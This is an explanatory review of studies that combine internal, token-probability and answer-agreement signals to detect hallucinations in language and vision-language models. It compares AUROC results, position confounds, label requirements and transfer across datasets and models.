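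A signal that correlates with a word's position may instead depend on the text before it, since later words have more preceding text. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects by testing objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later. First they removed all the earlier sentences, which changed both the object's position and the content before it. Then they restored the original caption and replaced the earlier sentences with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This changed the content but kept the position nearly the same. Subtracting the second change in score from the first gives the part due to position. If removal lowers a score by 1.00 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for 93% of the drop.

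| Signal | Share of the drop due to position |
|---|---|
| Contextual Lens | about 20% |
| GLSim | about 67% |
| SVAR | about 93% |
| PAS | about 98% |

So the four signals are less alike than their correlations suggest. SVAR and PAS respond almost entirely to position, whereas Contextual Lens responds mostly to the content of the earlier sentences. The percentages are approximate because the filler still carries some meaning and the calculation assumes the effects of position and content add up. Internal Confidence did not change in either intervention because it uses only the image patches. Surprisal and entropy rose in both, probably because an object word is harder to predict without a relevant lead-in.

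In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced each photograph with a blank grey image but kept the original caption and labels. A signal that depends on the photograph should then fall to chance. Surprisal, entropy and Internal Confidence did, and the two similarity signals (Contextual Lens and GLSim) fell to just above chance. SVAR and PAS barely changed for LLaVA-1.5-13B, so most of their accuracy on this model does not come from the image.

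### Adding the signals group by group

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the signals complement each other. They fitted logistic combinations on captions of 5,000 training images, starting with position and adding one group of signals at a time. They measured AUPRC on the 5,000 validation images.

| Signals in the combination | AUPRC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 | – |
| + SVAR and PAS (attention) | 0.53 | 0.02 |
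| + Contextual Lens and GLSim (similarity) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| + Internal Confidence (image only) | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| + surprisal and entropy (output probabilities) | 0.71 | 0.05 |

They treat the 0.02 gain from the attention signals as no real improvement. Dividing position by caption length helps more, giving 0.563 on its own. The full combination reaches an AUPRC of 0.71 and an AUROC of 0.89, much better than the best single internal signal on each metric (GLSim, with an AUPRC of 0.544, and PAS, with an AUROC of 0.834).

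PAS has the highest AUROC of the seven signals, yet adding PAS and SVAR to position improves detection very little. Surprisal and entropy have the lowest AUROCs, but adding them to a combination of all the others raises its AUROC by 0.05. A weak signal from a different source can therefore add more than a strong signal from the same source. By the condition in the constructed example, even a plain sum of position and entropy should beat position alone if their within-class correlation is below about 0.37.

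The grey images help explain this gain. Chen and colleagues used them to separate the hallucinations the model still produced without the photograph from those it did not. On hallucinations that persisted, every internal signal beat surprisal and entropy, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the rest, surprisal and entropy did about as well as the best internal signal and beat some others by up to 0.11. Surprisal and entropy seem to catch errors that come from misreading the image, which the position-dependent signals often miss.

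### How much the gains depend on order and model

The gain from each group of signals depends on which signals are already in the combination. If SVAR and PAS had been added first, they would have looked useful, because PAS alone has an AUPRC of 0.514, and position would then probably have added little. The 0.05 gain from surprisal and entropy is more convincing because they were added last, after all the other signals. The 0.05 gain from Internal Confidence is less certain, because surprisal and entropy might have provided some of it if they had been added earlier. Chen and colleagues report only one order. Fitting every subset of signals would show how much the gains depend on that order.

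In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of order by removing one type of feature at a time from a full detector. The detector was a small neural network that took separate attention statistics for each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads, output-probability features, word position and the number of times the caption had mentioned the object.

| Features | AUROC |
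|---|---|
| All | 0.935 |
| All except output probabilities | 0.929 |
| All except position | 0.920 |
| All except attention | 0.828 |
| Position and repetition only | 0.817 |

Here attention adds the most and the output probabilities add very little, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. The likely reason is that SVAR and PAS average over attention heads, which discards the differences between them. Zohrabi and colleagues show why averaged image attention adds so little to position. Correct objects get more image attention than hallucinated ones overall, but at most positions hallucinated objects get at least as much. The overall difference arises because attention to the image declines through the caption, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole dataset disappears or reverses within subgroups.

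Therefore, only these averages of attention are redundant with position, not attention in general. The usefulness of surprisal and entropy depends on how much the rest of the detector extracts from the model. However, the AUROCs from the two studies are not directly comparable, because Zohrabi and colleagues also count repeated mentions of an object, and correct objects are repeated more often.

The results also vary by model. In the next table, a group has a clear gain if Chen and colleagues specifically say it improves on the signals added before it.

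| Model | AUROC of position | Best internal signal | Groups with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.834 (PAS) | Similarity, image only, output probabilities |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.840 (PAS) | Similarity, image only, output probabilities |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.891 (PAS) | Similarity |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 (SVAR) | Attention |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 (SVAR) | Attention, similarity |
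| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.802 (GLSim) | Attention, similarity |

Attention does add to position on Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, where position is a weaker detector and leaves more room for improvement. The large gain from output probabilities occurs mostly on the two LLaVA models. On two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, adding more signals to position, attention and similarity helps little. The full combination was still the best on all six main models, so the extra signals did no harm with this much training data.

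Contextual Lens and GLSim both measure the similarity between hidden states, yet their scores have a very low correlation on Gemma-4. A developer cannot safely assume that signals found to be redundant on one model will be redundant on another.

### When small objects come first

Word position works as a detector only when hallucinated objects come late in the caption. Chen and colleagues changed the order by asking the models to describe the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see things first and the prominent objects afterwards. Someone might ask for this order when using a model to describe scenes to a blind person. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers compared the signals on objects that appeared in both the original and new captions.

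For LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, below Internal Confidence and both similarity signals. Position did no better than surprisal and entropy. The drop was also large for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but smaller for the other three models.

Chen and colleagues report results for their combined detector only on ordinary captions, but the formulas from the constructed example suggest how it could behave on others. Suppose that position and entropy have their measured AUROCs and are independent within each class, and that position then stops predicting hallucinations while entropy works as before.

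| Detector | AUROC, ordinary captions | AUROC, position uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Position alone | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| Best weights for ordinary captions | 0.875 | 0.635 |
| Plain average of entropy and three copies of position | 0.867 | 0.579 |

Both combinations beat the best single signal on ordinary captions but do worse than entropy alone after the change. The plain average loses more because three of its four inputs fail together. A detector that averages position, SVAR and PAS with one independent signal is close to this case, and its high AUROC on ordinary captions would not reveal the problem.

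Position can also become a weak signal when the prompt is ordinary. On Objects365, a second photograph collection, Qwen3VL's hallucinated objects did not reliably appear later than correct ones. The AUROC of position fell from 0.739 to 0.568, and that of PAS fell from 0.771 to 0.642. SVAR fell less, from 0.793 to 0.715.

Zohrabi and colleagues tested a trained combination under a harsher change. They selected hallucinated objects from positions 10–30 and correct ones from positions 110–130, reversing the usual relationship between position and hallucination. A network trained in the usual way on all the features classified 52.7% of these objects correctly, barely better than guessing.

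Their alternative models position and internal signals separately. They train the main network on data resampled so that half the objects are hallucinated at every position and repetition count. Because position no longer predicts hallucination in this data, the network has to learn from the internal signals. A second, smaller model estimates the risk from position and repetition alone, and the detector multiplies the odds from the two models.

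This method raised accuracy on the reversed objects to 62.3%. In ordinary use, the main network performed about as well when trained with resampling (AUROC 0.923) as without it (0.922). Accuracy on the reversed objects is still poor, partly because the smaller model continues to rate late objects as risky. But a developer who knows that the order has changed could refit only the smaller model, using labelled captions of the new kind.

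## Six token-probability scores against a mixed set

In the caption experiments, several signals depended on word position, and a detector that combined them could fail when the order of objects changed. The largest recent study of question answering gives much stronger support for combining signals. Chauhan and colleagues at CVS Health found that the best trained combination beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings. In a second test, they combined only six scores, all calculated from token probabilities, and beat the best of the six in just 11 of 20 settings.

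### Design of the study

They tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on nine datasets. Five of the datasets have 1,000 short-answer questions each. BigMath and OpenR1-Math contain mathematics problems, HotpotQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and DROP tests reading comprehension. Two more datasets contain 1,052 programming problems in total, which the researchers pooled into one task for the main test. For the last two, each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms, and the detector scored every claim separately. The eight tasks and four models make 32 settings.

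Each short answer has 19 signals. Six come from the answer's own token probabilities, and seven measure its agreement with ten more replies to the same question. Four combine probabilities with agreement, and the other two are stated confidence and P(True). Each claim in a paragraph has eight signals. Six measure how well the other replies support the claim, and the other two are again stated confidence and P(True).

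For each setting, the researchers made 25 random splits of the data, fitted the combinations on up to 70% of it and averaged the AUROC on the other 30%. They compared four methods, including logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, random forests and boosted trees. A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the answers. Boosted trees are small trees added one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

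The fourth method is a constrained weighted average, which Bouchard and Chauhan introduced in 2025. It searches for the weights that give the highest AUROC on the training answers, with each weight between 0 and 1 and all of them adding up to 1. Because the method cannot subtract a signal, it cannot use suppressors.

### Results with all the signals

The table gives the AUROC of the best single signal, followed by that of the best combination, for the short-answer tasks.

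| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.857 → 0.850 | 0.824 → 0.882 | 0.839 → 0.853 | 0.846 → 0.878 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.861 → 0.902 | 0.832 → 0.898 | 0.811 → 0.819 | 0.738 → 0.778 |
| DROP | 0.699 → 0.741 | 0.687 → 0.740 | 0.715 → 0.767 | 0.647 → 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | 0.818 → 0.822 | 0.807 → 0.841 | 0.737 → 0.771 | 0.758 → 0.785 |
| SimpleQA | 0.817 → 0.832 | 0.845 → 0.863 | 0.838 → 0.874 | 0.784 → 0.782 |

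The combination was better in 18 of these 20 settings, with a median improvement of 0.034 over all 20. It was also better in all 12 programming and paragraph settings, by 0.01 to 0.04.

The largest gain was on OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best single signal there, which measures how rarely the other replies contradict the answer, has an AUROC of 0.83, and P(True) has one of 0.79. If their errors were independent within each class, the formula from the constructed example would give their best combination an AUROC of about 0.895. The full combination reached 0.898. Other signals may have contributed, but the result is what one would expect if agreement and self-assessment mostly fail on different answers.

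Some of the "single" signals are themselves combinations, so the baseline already includes part of the benefit of combining. CoCoA, for example, multiplies the length-adjusted probability of the answer by its average similarity to the other replies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HotpotQA, these two factors have AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.76, and their product has 0.81, the highest of the 19 signals. CoCoA needs no labels, and it is the best single signal in at least three of the 20 short-answer settings.

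### Choosing the winner on the test answers

Choosing the best single signal on the test answers favours the baseline, but the headline result also uses the best of four combination methods in each setting, which favours the combination. The next table counts each method separately, using the published two-decimal AUROCs.

| Method | Better than the best single signal | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
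| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Constrained weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Boosted trees | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Best of the four | 29 | 2 | 1 |

Rounding turns one of the 30 wins into a tie, leaving 29. A developer who always used logistic regression would have kept 25 of those wins over a single signal chosen with hindsight and done worse than the single signal in two settings. The case for combining therefore doesn't depend on picking the best of the four methods.

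Both losses for logistic regression are on mathematics with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where P(True) is far better than every other signal. On BigMath, logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.86 for P(True). A shortage of wrong answers could explain this gap. The model got 94% of the problems right, so the 700 training answers include only about 42 wrong ones. For estimating the separations, this sample is about as informative as 160 answers split evenly between right and wrong. If the other 18 signals added nothing to P(True), estimation error alone would lower the AUROC from 0.857 to about 0.834.

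The other setting in which no method won, SimpleQA with GPT-4o-mini, is also imbalanced, with only 8% of the answers correct. But imbalance does not always prevent a gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 93% of BigMath correctly, and the best combination still raised the AUROC by 0.058.

On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average reached only 0.80, although putting all the weight on P(True) would have given 0.86. The search tried only 1,000 sets of weights for 19 signals, so it may never have come close to that solution. A method can therefore do worse than its best single signal because its fitting procedure does not find the best weights.

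Combining also seemed to improve calibration. In 29 of the 32 settings, the best combination had a smaller average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy than any single signal. Much of this improvement probably comes from fitting to labels, which a developer could also do with one signal. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average and logistic regression both have an AUROC of 0.83, but the gap is 0.42 for the weighted average and 0.08 for logistic regression, which is fitted to output a probability.

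### How many labels a combination needs

On short answers, the weighted average usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, and logistic regression after 200 to 300. On a few datasets, including OpenR1-Math, logistic regression kept improving up to 400 or 500. The two tree methods generally needed 300 to 500 labels.

The number of labels can be misleading when one class is rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers 93% of HotpotQA correctly, so 100 randomly chosen answers contain about seven errors. A developer may then need to label many more answers or deliberately look for wrong ones.

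Boosted trees sometimes got worse with more data. On the river claims, their AUROC fell from 0.675 with 20% of the data to 0.669 with 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.674 to 0.663 for GPT-4o-mini. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data, but that explanation seems incomplete because more data normally reduces overfitting. Logistic regression, a less flexible method, did better on the same two sets of claims, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.68.

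### Moving to a related dataset

The researchers also fitted combinations on one dataset and tested them on another of the same kind. They did this in both directions for the two mathematics sets, the two factual sets and the two sets of paragraphs, and in one direction for programming. The transferred combination beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. The largest loss was on programming with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the combination had an AUROC of 0.79 and the best single signal had 0.81. The transferred combination's AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination fitted on the new dataset.

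Some of these transfers are demanding. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 93% of HotpotQA right but only 31% of SimpleQA, so the share of hallucinations differs greatly between the two. But the researchers did not transfer a combination between models or between kinds of task, such as from mathematics to factual questions, and they warn that the losses there could be substantially larger.

A detector that still ranks answers well may also need a new threshold. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds on one dataset to catch a target share of hallucinations, then applied them to another. For P(True) with Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, the share caught differed from the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the thresholds came from other questions in the same dataset, and by 25.5 points when they came from school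 mathematics. AUROC does not measure this error because it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

### The six token-probability scores

The first of the six scores is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. The second adjusts that probability for length, and the third is the lowest token probability. The other three are the average gap between the two most probable tokens, the average entropy and the highest entropy. If the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.60, the first three scores are all 0.60 and the two entropy scores are equal. The six scores then have only three different values, all computed from one probability distribution. In longer answers the scores differ more, but they are still computed from the same list of distributions.

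This table gives the AUROC of the best of the six scores, followed by that of their best combination.

| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.744 → 0.737 | 0.722 → 0.717 | 0.839 → 0.848 | 0.847 → 0.858 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.697 → 0.744 | 0.617 → 0.634 | 0.806 → 0.810 | 0.713 → 0.754 |
| DROP | 0.686 → 0.686 | 0.687 → 0.689 | 0.696 → 0.696 | 0.625 → 0.632 |
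| HotpotQA | 0.769 → 0.767 | 0.736 → 0.733 | 0.732 → 0.730 | 0.748 → 0.754 |
| SimpleQA | 0.611 → 0.611 | 0.542 → 0.539 | 0.842 → 0.852 | 0.781 → 0.783 |

The combination gains in 11 settings, ties in three and loses in six. The median change is a gain of 0.002, and no loss exceeds 0.007. Combining redundant scores therefore improved results very little in most settings here, and never made them much worse.

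On DROP with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the six scores have AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.69. If their errors were independent within each class, the best combination would reach about 0.86, but the measured value is 0.686. Estimation error could account for about 0.01 of the shortfall, so nearly all of it must come from overlap among the scores.

The small losses are also no larger than estimation error would cause. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath, with five redundant scores and 42 wrong answers, estimation error would lower the AUROC by about 0.017 if large weights were not penalized. The measured loss was 0.007.

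Answer length may explain the two large gains, both on OpenR1-Math. The logarithm of the whole answer's probability equals the number of tokens times the logarithm of the length-adjusted probability. A detector with both scores can therefore calculate the answer's length, which neither score gives alone. If models write longer answers to the problems they get wrong, length would be a useful additional signal.

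### Signals that need only text

When Chauhan and colleagues combined only signals that need no token probabilities, the combination beat the best single signal in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other. The median gain was 0.024. They attribute this to the different ways the signals measure agreement, which include exact matches, contradictions, similarity of wording and grouping by meaning.

Stated confidence may account for some of the gain, because the researchers also class it as a text-only signal. The largest gain was on OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.785. On that dataset, stated confidence was nearly as accurate as the best agreement signal, and it comes from a different source. The researchers did not test agreement signals without stated confidence.

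They also describe the text-only combinations as nearly as effective as the full ones, which seems too generous. The 19 wins are against the best text-only signal. Against the best single signal of any kind, the text-only combination wins ten times, ties once and loses nine. The full combination beats it in 19 of 20 settings, by a median of 0.031. A developer with access to token probabilities would usually do better to include them in a mixed set.

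The one exception is HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the text-only combination has an AUROC of 0.857 and the full one has 0.822. The two tests probably used different answers or different splits, so the extra signals may not explain the 0.035 drop. The best single signal has an AUROC of 0.828 in the text-only test and 0.818 in the full test, which would be impossible on the same answers because the full set includes every text-only signal. The detailed results for this dataset also show no text-only signal with an AUROC above 0.82.

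Each test split contains only about 21 wrong answers, so small differences in the data could change the AUROC a great deal. Its standard error on one split is about 0.06. Averaging over 25 splits reduces this error less than averaging over 25 independent test sets would, because all the splits reuse the same 1,000 questions. This comparison is therefore poor evidence that the extra signals hurt performance. Fitting both combinations on identical splits would settle whether they did.

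### Averages and fitted weights with 100 labels

Bakman and colleagues tested combinations of up to 19 signals with only 100 labelled answers. They measured performance by the prediction rejection ratio, which summarises the accuracy of the remaining answers as the detector withholds more of them, starting with those it rates riskiest. A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1, so these figures are not comparable with AUROC.

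| Method | Trivia, Llama-3-8B | Trivia, GPT-4o-mini | School maths, Llama-3-8B | School maths, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model, normalised scores | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Linear model, calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
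| Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging the raw scores does badly mainly because the signals have different scales. A log-probability has no lower limit, whereas a stated confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the signals with the widest ranges dominate the average. Normalising subtracts each signal's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation. This improves the average in all four settings, but on school mathematics the average still does worse than the best single signal.

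Linear models with normalised or calibrated scores match the best single signal in one setting and beat it slightly in the other three. The single decision tree does far worse. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that their forests and boosted trees did better because averaging or adding many trees reduces the instability of one tree.

The 100 labels don't include those used earlier to train two of the signals, which are themselves detectors fitted to 18,000 and 13,000 labelled answers. When Bakman and colleagues removed both, the best single-signal score for Llama-3-8B on school mathematics fell from 0.72 to 0.59. On trivia, the average of the normalised scores still beat the best remaining signal for both models. On school mathematics with GPT-4o-mini, none of their combinations beat the best remaining signal, which scored 0.64.

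### Semantic entropy and a correctness probe

Two signals from different sources can still combine badly. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combined semantic entropy with a probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The probe reads a hidden state just before the answer begins. On trivia, the overall correlation between the two signals ranges from 0.34 to 0.54 across four small open models, so they appear to contain different information.

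Each cell lists the AUROCs of semantic entropy, the probe, and a logistic combination of the two, in that order. BioASQ and MedicalQA contain biomedical and medical questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884, 0.813 → 0.863 | 0.737, 0.669 → 0.702 | 0.688, 0.642 → 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844, 0.888 → 0.910 | 0.717, 0.709 → 0.722 | 0.648, 0.671 → 0.681 |
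| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752, 0.752 → 0.785 | 0.777, 0.746 → 0.761 | 0.701, 0.755 → 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823, 0.750 → 0.796 | 0.811, 0.759 → 0.791 | 0.772, 0.569 → 0.628 |

The combination beats the better of its two signals in only five of the 12 cases. It helps Qwen on every dataset, and on trivia the reason is fairly clear. Many of Qwen's answers, including some wrong ones, have a semantic entropy of exactly 0, and the probe can still rank them by risk.

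Phillips and colleagues report that adding the probe consistently improves AUROC over the entropy signals alone. But in their detailed results, averaged over the four models, the combination has a lower AUROC than semantic entropy alone on BioASQ (0.744 vs. 0.760) and MedicalQA (0.691 vs. 0.702).

In the worst case, Ministral on MedicalQA, the combination's AUROC is 0.144 below that of semantic entropy. The likely cause is that the researchers fitted the probe and the combination on the same 700 questions. A probe with thousands of inputs usually performs much better on its training data than on new data, so the combination gives it too much weight. The researchers mention this bias but call it mild. Stacking avoids it by fitting the combination to the probe's scores on held-out answers. A shortage of labels cannot explain the gap, because estimation error with two signals and 700 training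 questions should lower the AUROC by only about 0.002. The test sets have only about 150 questions each, so the smaller losses in the table may be due to chance.

A combination can have a lower AUROC than a single score and still be better for deciding which answers to withhold. On BioASQ with Ministral, the combination had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy but a better trade-off between the number of questions answered and the error rate among them. Its area measuring excess errors was 0.114, compared with 0.132 for semantic entropy. This can happen because that measure gives more weight than AUROC to errors among the answers a detector rates safest.

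### Differences between models and tasks

Xiong, Santilli and colleagues at Apple published a result that appears to conflict with the weak performance of the six token-probability scores. In *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, they tested signals on six datasets with six models and found that a simple combination of signals from a single answer can match or beat the best existing methods. Signals based on repeated answers usually need five to ten calls to the model, yet they improved AUROC by at most 0.02 in more than 65% of settings.

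Chauhan and colleagues compared the six-score combination with the best of the same six scores, whereas Xiong and colleagues compared their combination with the best methods of any kind. By the second standard, the six-score combination does well on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, where it beats the best single signal of any kind in four of ten settings and comes within 0.007 of it in four more. It does badly on Google's two Gemini models, where it beats the best single signal in only one of ten settings. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its AUROC is 0.539, against 0.845 for the best single signal.

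One possible reason is that the Gemini 2.5 models can reason at length before they answer. This reasoning may fix the answer's wording beforehand, so that even a wrong answer gets high token probabilities. The choice of single-answer signals could also matter, because a combination can include stated confidence as well as token probabilities without needing repeated answers.

The task also affects which signals deserve the most weight. Xiong and colleagues found that repeated answers had a clear advantage only on questions that test knowledge, while probes did well mainly on mathematical reasoning and truthfulness tests. This could explain why, after normalisation, Bakman and colleagues' equal average of 19 signals matched or beat the best single signal on trivia but fell below it on school mathematics. Twelve of the 19 signals compare or average several replies, so an equal average gives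 most of its weight to one kind of evidence. The linear models in the same study, which could shift weight towards the signals that worked on each task, did at least as well as the best single signal on both.

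## Four families of internal signals in fifteen combinations

The caption experiments added groups of signals in one fixed order, so each group's gain depended on the groups before it. Liu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore avoided this problem by training a detector on every subset of four families of internal signals. Their final combination beat the strongest family in all eight comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.020 in AUROC. Simpler ways of combining the same four families sometimes did worse than the strongest family alone.

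### The four families

The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, answer each question twice, once from memory and once with relevant passages in the prompt. They trained their detector, BEATRICE, on 30,000 questions that require linking several facts, and tested it on 1,500 more from the same datasets. They also tested it on PopQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA, which have simpler questions and were not used for training or design choices.

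BEATRICE computes all its signals from one pass through the model, so it doesn't need repeated answers. Some of these signals depend on how a language model builds its hidden states. Each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward component, each of which adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream.

| Family | What it records for each token |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | The whole hidden-state vector at layer 17, the best layer on validation data |
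| Token probabilities | Five numbers, including surprisal and entropy |
| Residual-stream contributions | The size of the vector each component adds, and how far it pushes the model towards the token it wrote |
| Attention | How much attention flows between the passage, question and answer, and how widely it spreads |

These families must share some information, because the hidden state at layer 17 contains everything the earlier layers added, and the model calculates its token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state.

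### Joining features or predictions

Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they call an encoder, for each of the 15 subsets of the four families. Four encoders use one family each, six use two, four use three and one uses all four. Each encoder joins its families' numbers at each token, summarises them over the passage, question and answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

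Early fusion joins the features before training, as these encoders do. The network can then learn patterns that appear only when two signals coincide, such as a low probability and scattered attention at the same token. However, a strong family can dominate training, leaving the network to learn little from the weaker ones. Late fusion joins the predictions of separately trained encoders, as stacking does. This protects the weaker families but loses the patterns within individual tokens. BEATRICE uses both methods and joins the encoders' outputs with a second trained network.

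Hidden states were by far the most accurate family when used alone. The best encoder used three families, including hidden states, and adding the fourth did not improve it. Early fusion helped mainly when both families were weak. An encoder for token probabilities and attention beat the better of the two single-family encoders in 17 of 20 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.008. Pairs that included hidden states gained almost nothing.

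### Forward selection

Fifteen encoders can form 32,767 different sets, too many to test. Liu and colleagues used greedy forward selection, which builds one set step by step:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining encoder in turn. For each one, train a new late-fusion network and measure its AUROC on validation questions, averaged over three training runs.
3. Keep the encoder that gives the highest AUROC.
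4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best remaining encoder would add less than 0.0005.

For answers from memory, the search selected three encoders. The first uses hidden states and residual contributions; the second uses hidden states, token probabilities and attention; and the third uses hidden states and attention. The search took four rounds and evaluated 15 + 14 + 13 + 12 = 54 candidate sets.

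The method avoids most redundancy because it selects each encoder based on how much that encoder adds to those already chosen. A near-copy of a chosen encoder adds almost nothing, so the search skips it even if its individual AUROC is high. Picking the three encoders with the highest individual AUROCs could select near-copies.

Greedy selection never removes an encoder it has added, and it can miss two that help only when added together. The researchers therefore tested every set of three encoders, 455 in all for answers from memory. The greedy choice ranked at or near the top. When they repeated the whole procedure with a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, the greedy choice was the best set of three.

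The stopping rule is lenient. On 1,500 test questions, the standard error of the difference between BEATRICE and hidden states alone was about 0.004, eight times the required gain of 0.0005. An encoder could therefore pass by chance, so the researchers needed separate test data to measure the final gain.

For answers from memory, late fusion of all 15 encoders scored within 0.002 of the selected three on every test set, so the redundant encoders did no harm with this much training data. Selection would let a developer run fewer small networks, but the selected encoders together use all four families, so the developer would still have to extract every signal.

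For answers with passages, the search could also choose encoders from the model's earlier attempt at the same question without passages. The search kept one of these encoders, but leaving them all out lowered the AUROC by at most 0.006. On Gemma, nine of the ten best sets contained none, so their value depends on the model.

### The gain over hidden states alone

The table gives AUROCs for four detectors. "Multi-fact" refers to test questions from the same datasets as the training questions.

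| Test set | Hidden states alone | Four single-family encoders, late fusion | One encoder with all four families | Selected encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory: multi-fact | 0.834 | 0.837 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| From memory: PopQA | 0.917 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.924 |
| From memory: NQ | 0.795 | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| From memory: TriviaQA | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| With passages: multi-fact | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.932 |
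| With passages: PopQA | 0.941 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| With passages: NQ | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| With passages: TriviaQA | 0.910 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.930 |

Training one detector per family and combining their predictions did worse than using hidden states alone in four of the eight comparisons. A single encoder that took all four families as input did worse than hidden states alone in three. A shortage of labels probably isn't the cause, since there were 30,000 training questions.

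A change in the data is a more plausible explanation, at least for answers from memory. The best combination without hidden states reached 0.832 on the multi-fact questions, almost the same as hidden states alone. On NQ it reached only 0.754, compared with 0.795 for hidden states. A network trained on multi-fact questions would therefore give the weaker families too much weight on NQ.

Liu and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test whether BEATRICE's gains could be due to chance. They drew test questions at random, with replacement, and calculated the AUROCs of BEATRICE and the hidden-state encoder on the same draw. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval. Pairing matters because a draw with many hard questions lowers both AUROCs but changes their difference much less, which separate intervals for the two detectors would ignore.

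The gain on NQ was 0.021 from memory (interval 0.011 to 0.032) and 0.016 with passages (0.005 to 0.027). On TriviaQA with passages it was 0.019 (0.011 to 0.028). These results support the range of 0.016 to 0.021 that Liu and colleagues give for the held-out datasets, but that range leaves out three smaller gains. TriviaQA from memory gained 0.010, with an interval that starts at 0.000, and PopQA gained 0.007 and 0.006, with intervals that include zero. (The bootstrap uses only examples that both detectors share, so its figures differ slightly from the table's.)

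BEATRICE also loses to some existing detectors that use fewer signals. On Gemma, they beat it in three of eight comparisons, but by at most 0.014. In another test, the researchers replaced the datasets' own passages with ones from a real search system. Over all six datasets, BEATRICE had an AUROC of 0.891, versus 0.852 for the best competitor, a probe on hidden states. But the probe did better on TriviaQA (0.910 vs. 0.899) and on MuSiQue, one of the multi-fact datasets (0.811 vs. 0.798).

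### Where repeated answers still win

When the model answered TriviaQA questions from memory, a version of semantic entropy that needs ten extra answers per question scored 0.921, beating BEATRICE by 0.046 (interval 0.026 to 0.066). Liu and colleagues note that the model answers 71% of these questions correctly and argue that agreement among repeated answers tracks correctness closely when a model knows the subject.

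That explanation does not cover HotpotQA, one of the multi-fact datasets. The model answered only 38% of HotpotQA questions correctly from memory, yet a score based on contradictions between replies had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.844 for BEATRICE. With 500 test questions, this smaller difference could be due to chance. On PopQA and NQ, BEATRICE led the best repeated-answer method by 0.018 and 0.012, but neither lead was statistically significant.

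None of the 15 combinations includes agreement between answers, so the study cannot show whether agreement would improve on the internal signals. Agreement comes from a different source, so it would be a natural fifth family to test.

However, the contradiction score can mean the opposite for another model. On Gemma's multi-fact answers from memory, its AUROC was 0.199. Gemma often repeated the same refusal or wrong answer, so agreement became a sign of error. A combination fitted to Gemma's answers could reverse the score with a negative weight, but a fixed average that treats agreement as a sign of correctness would get worse.

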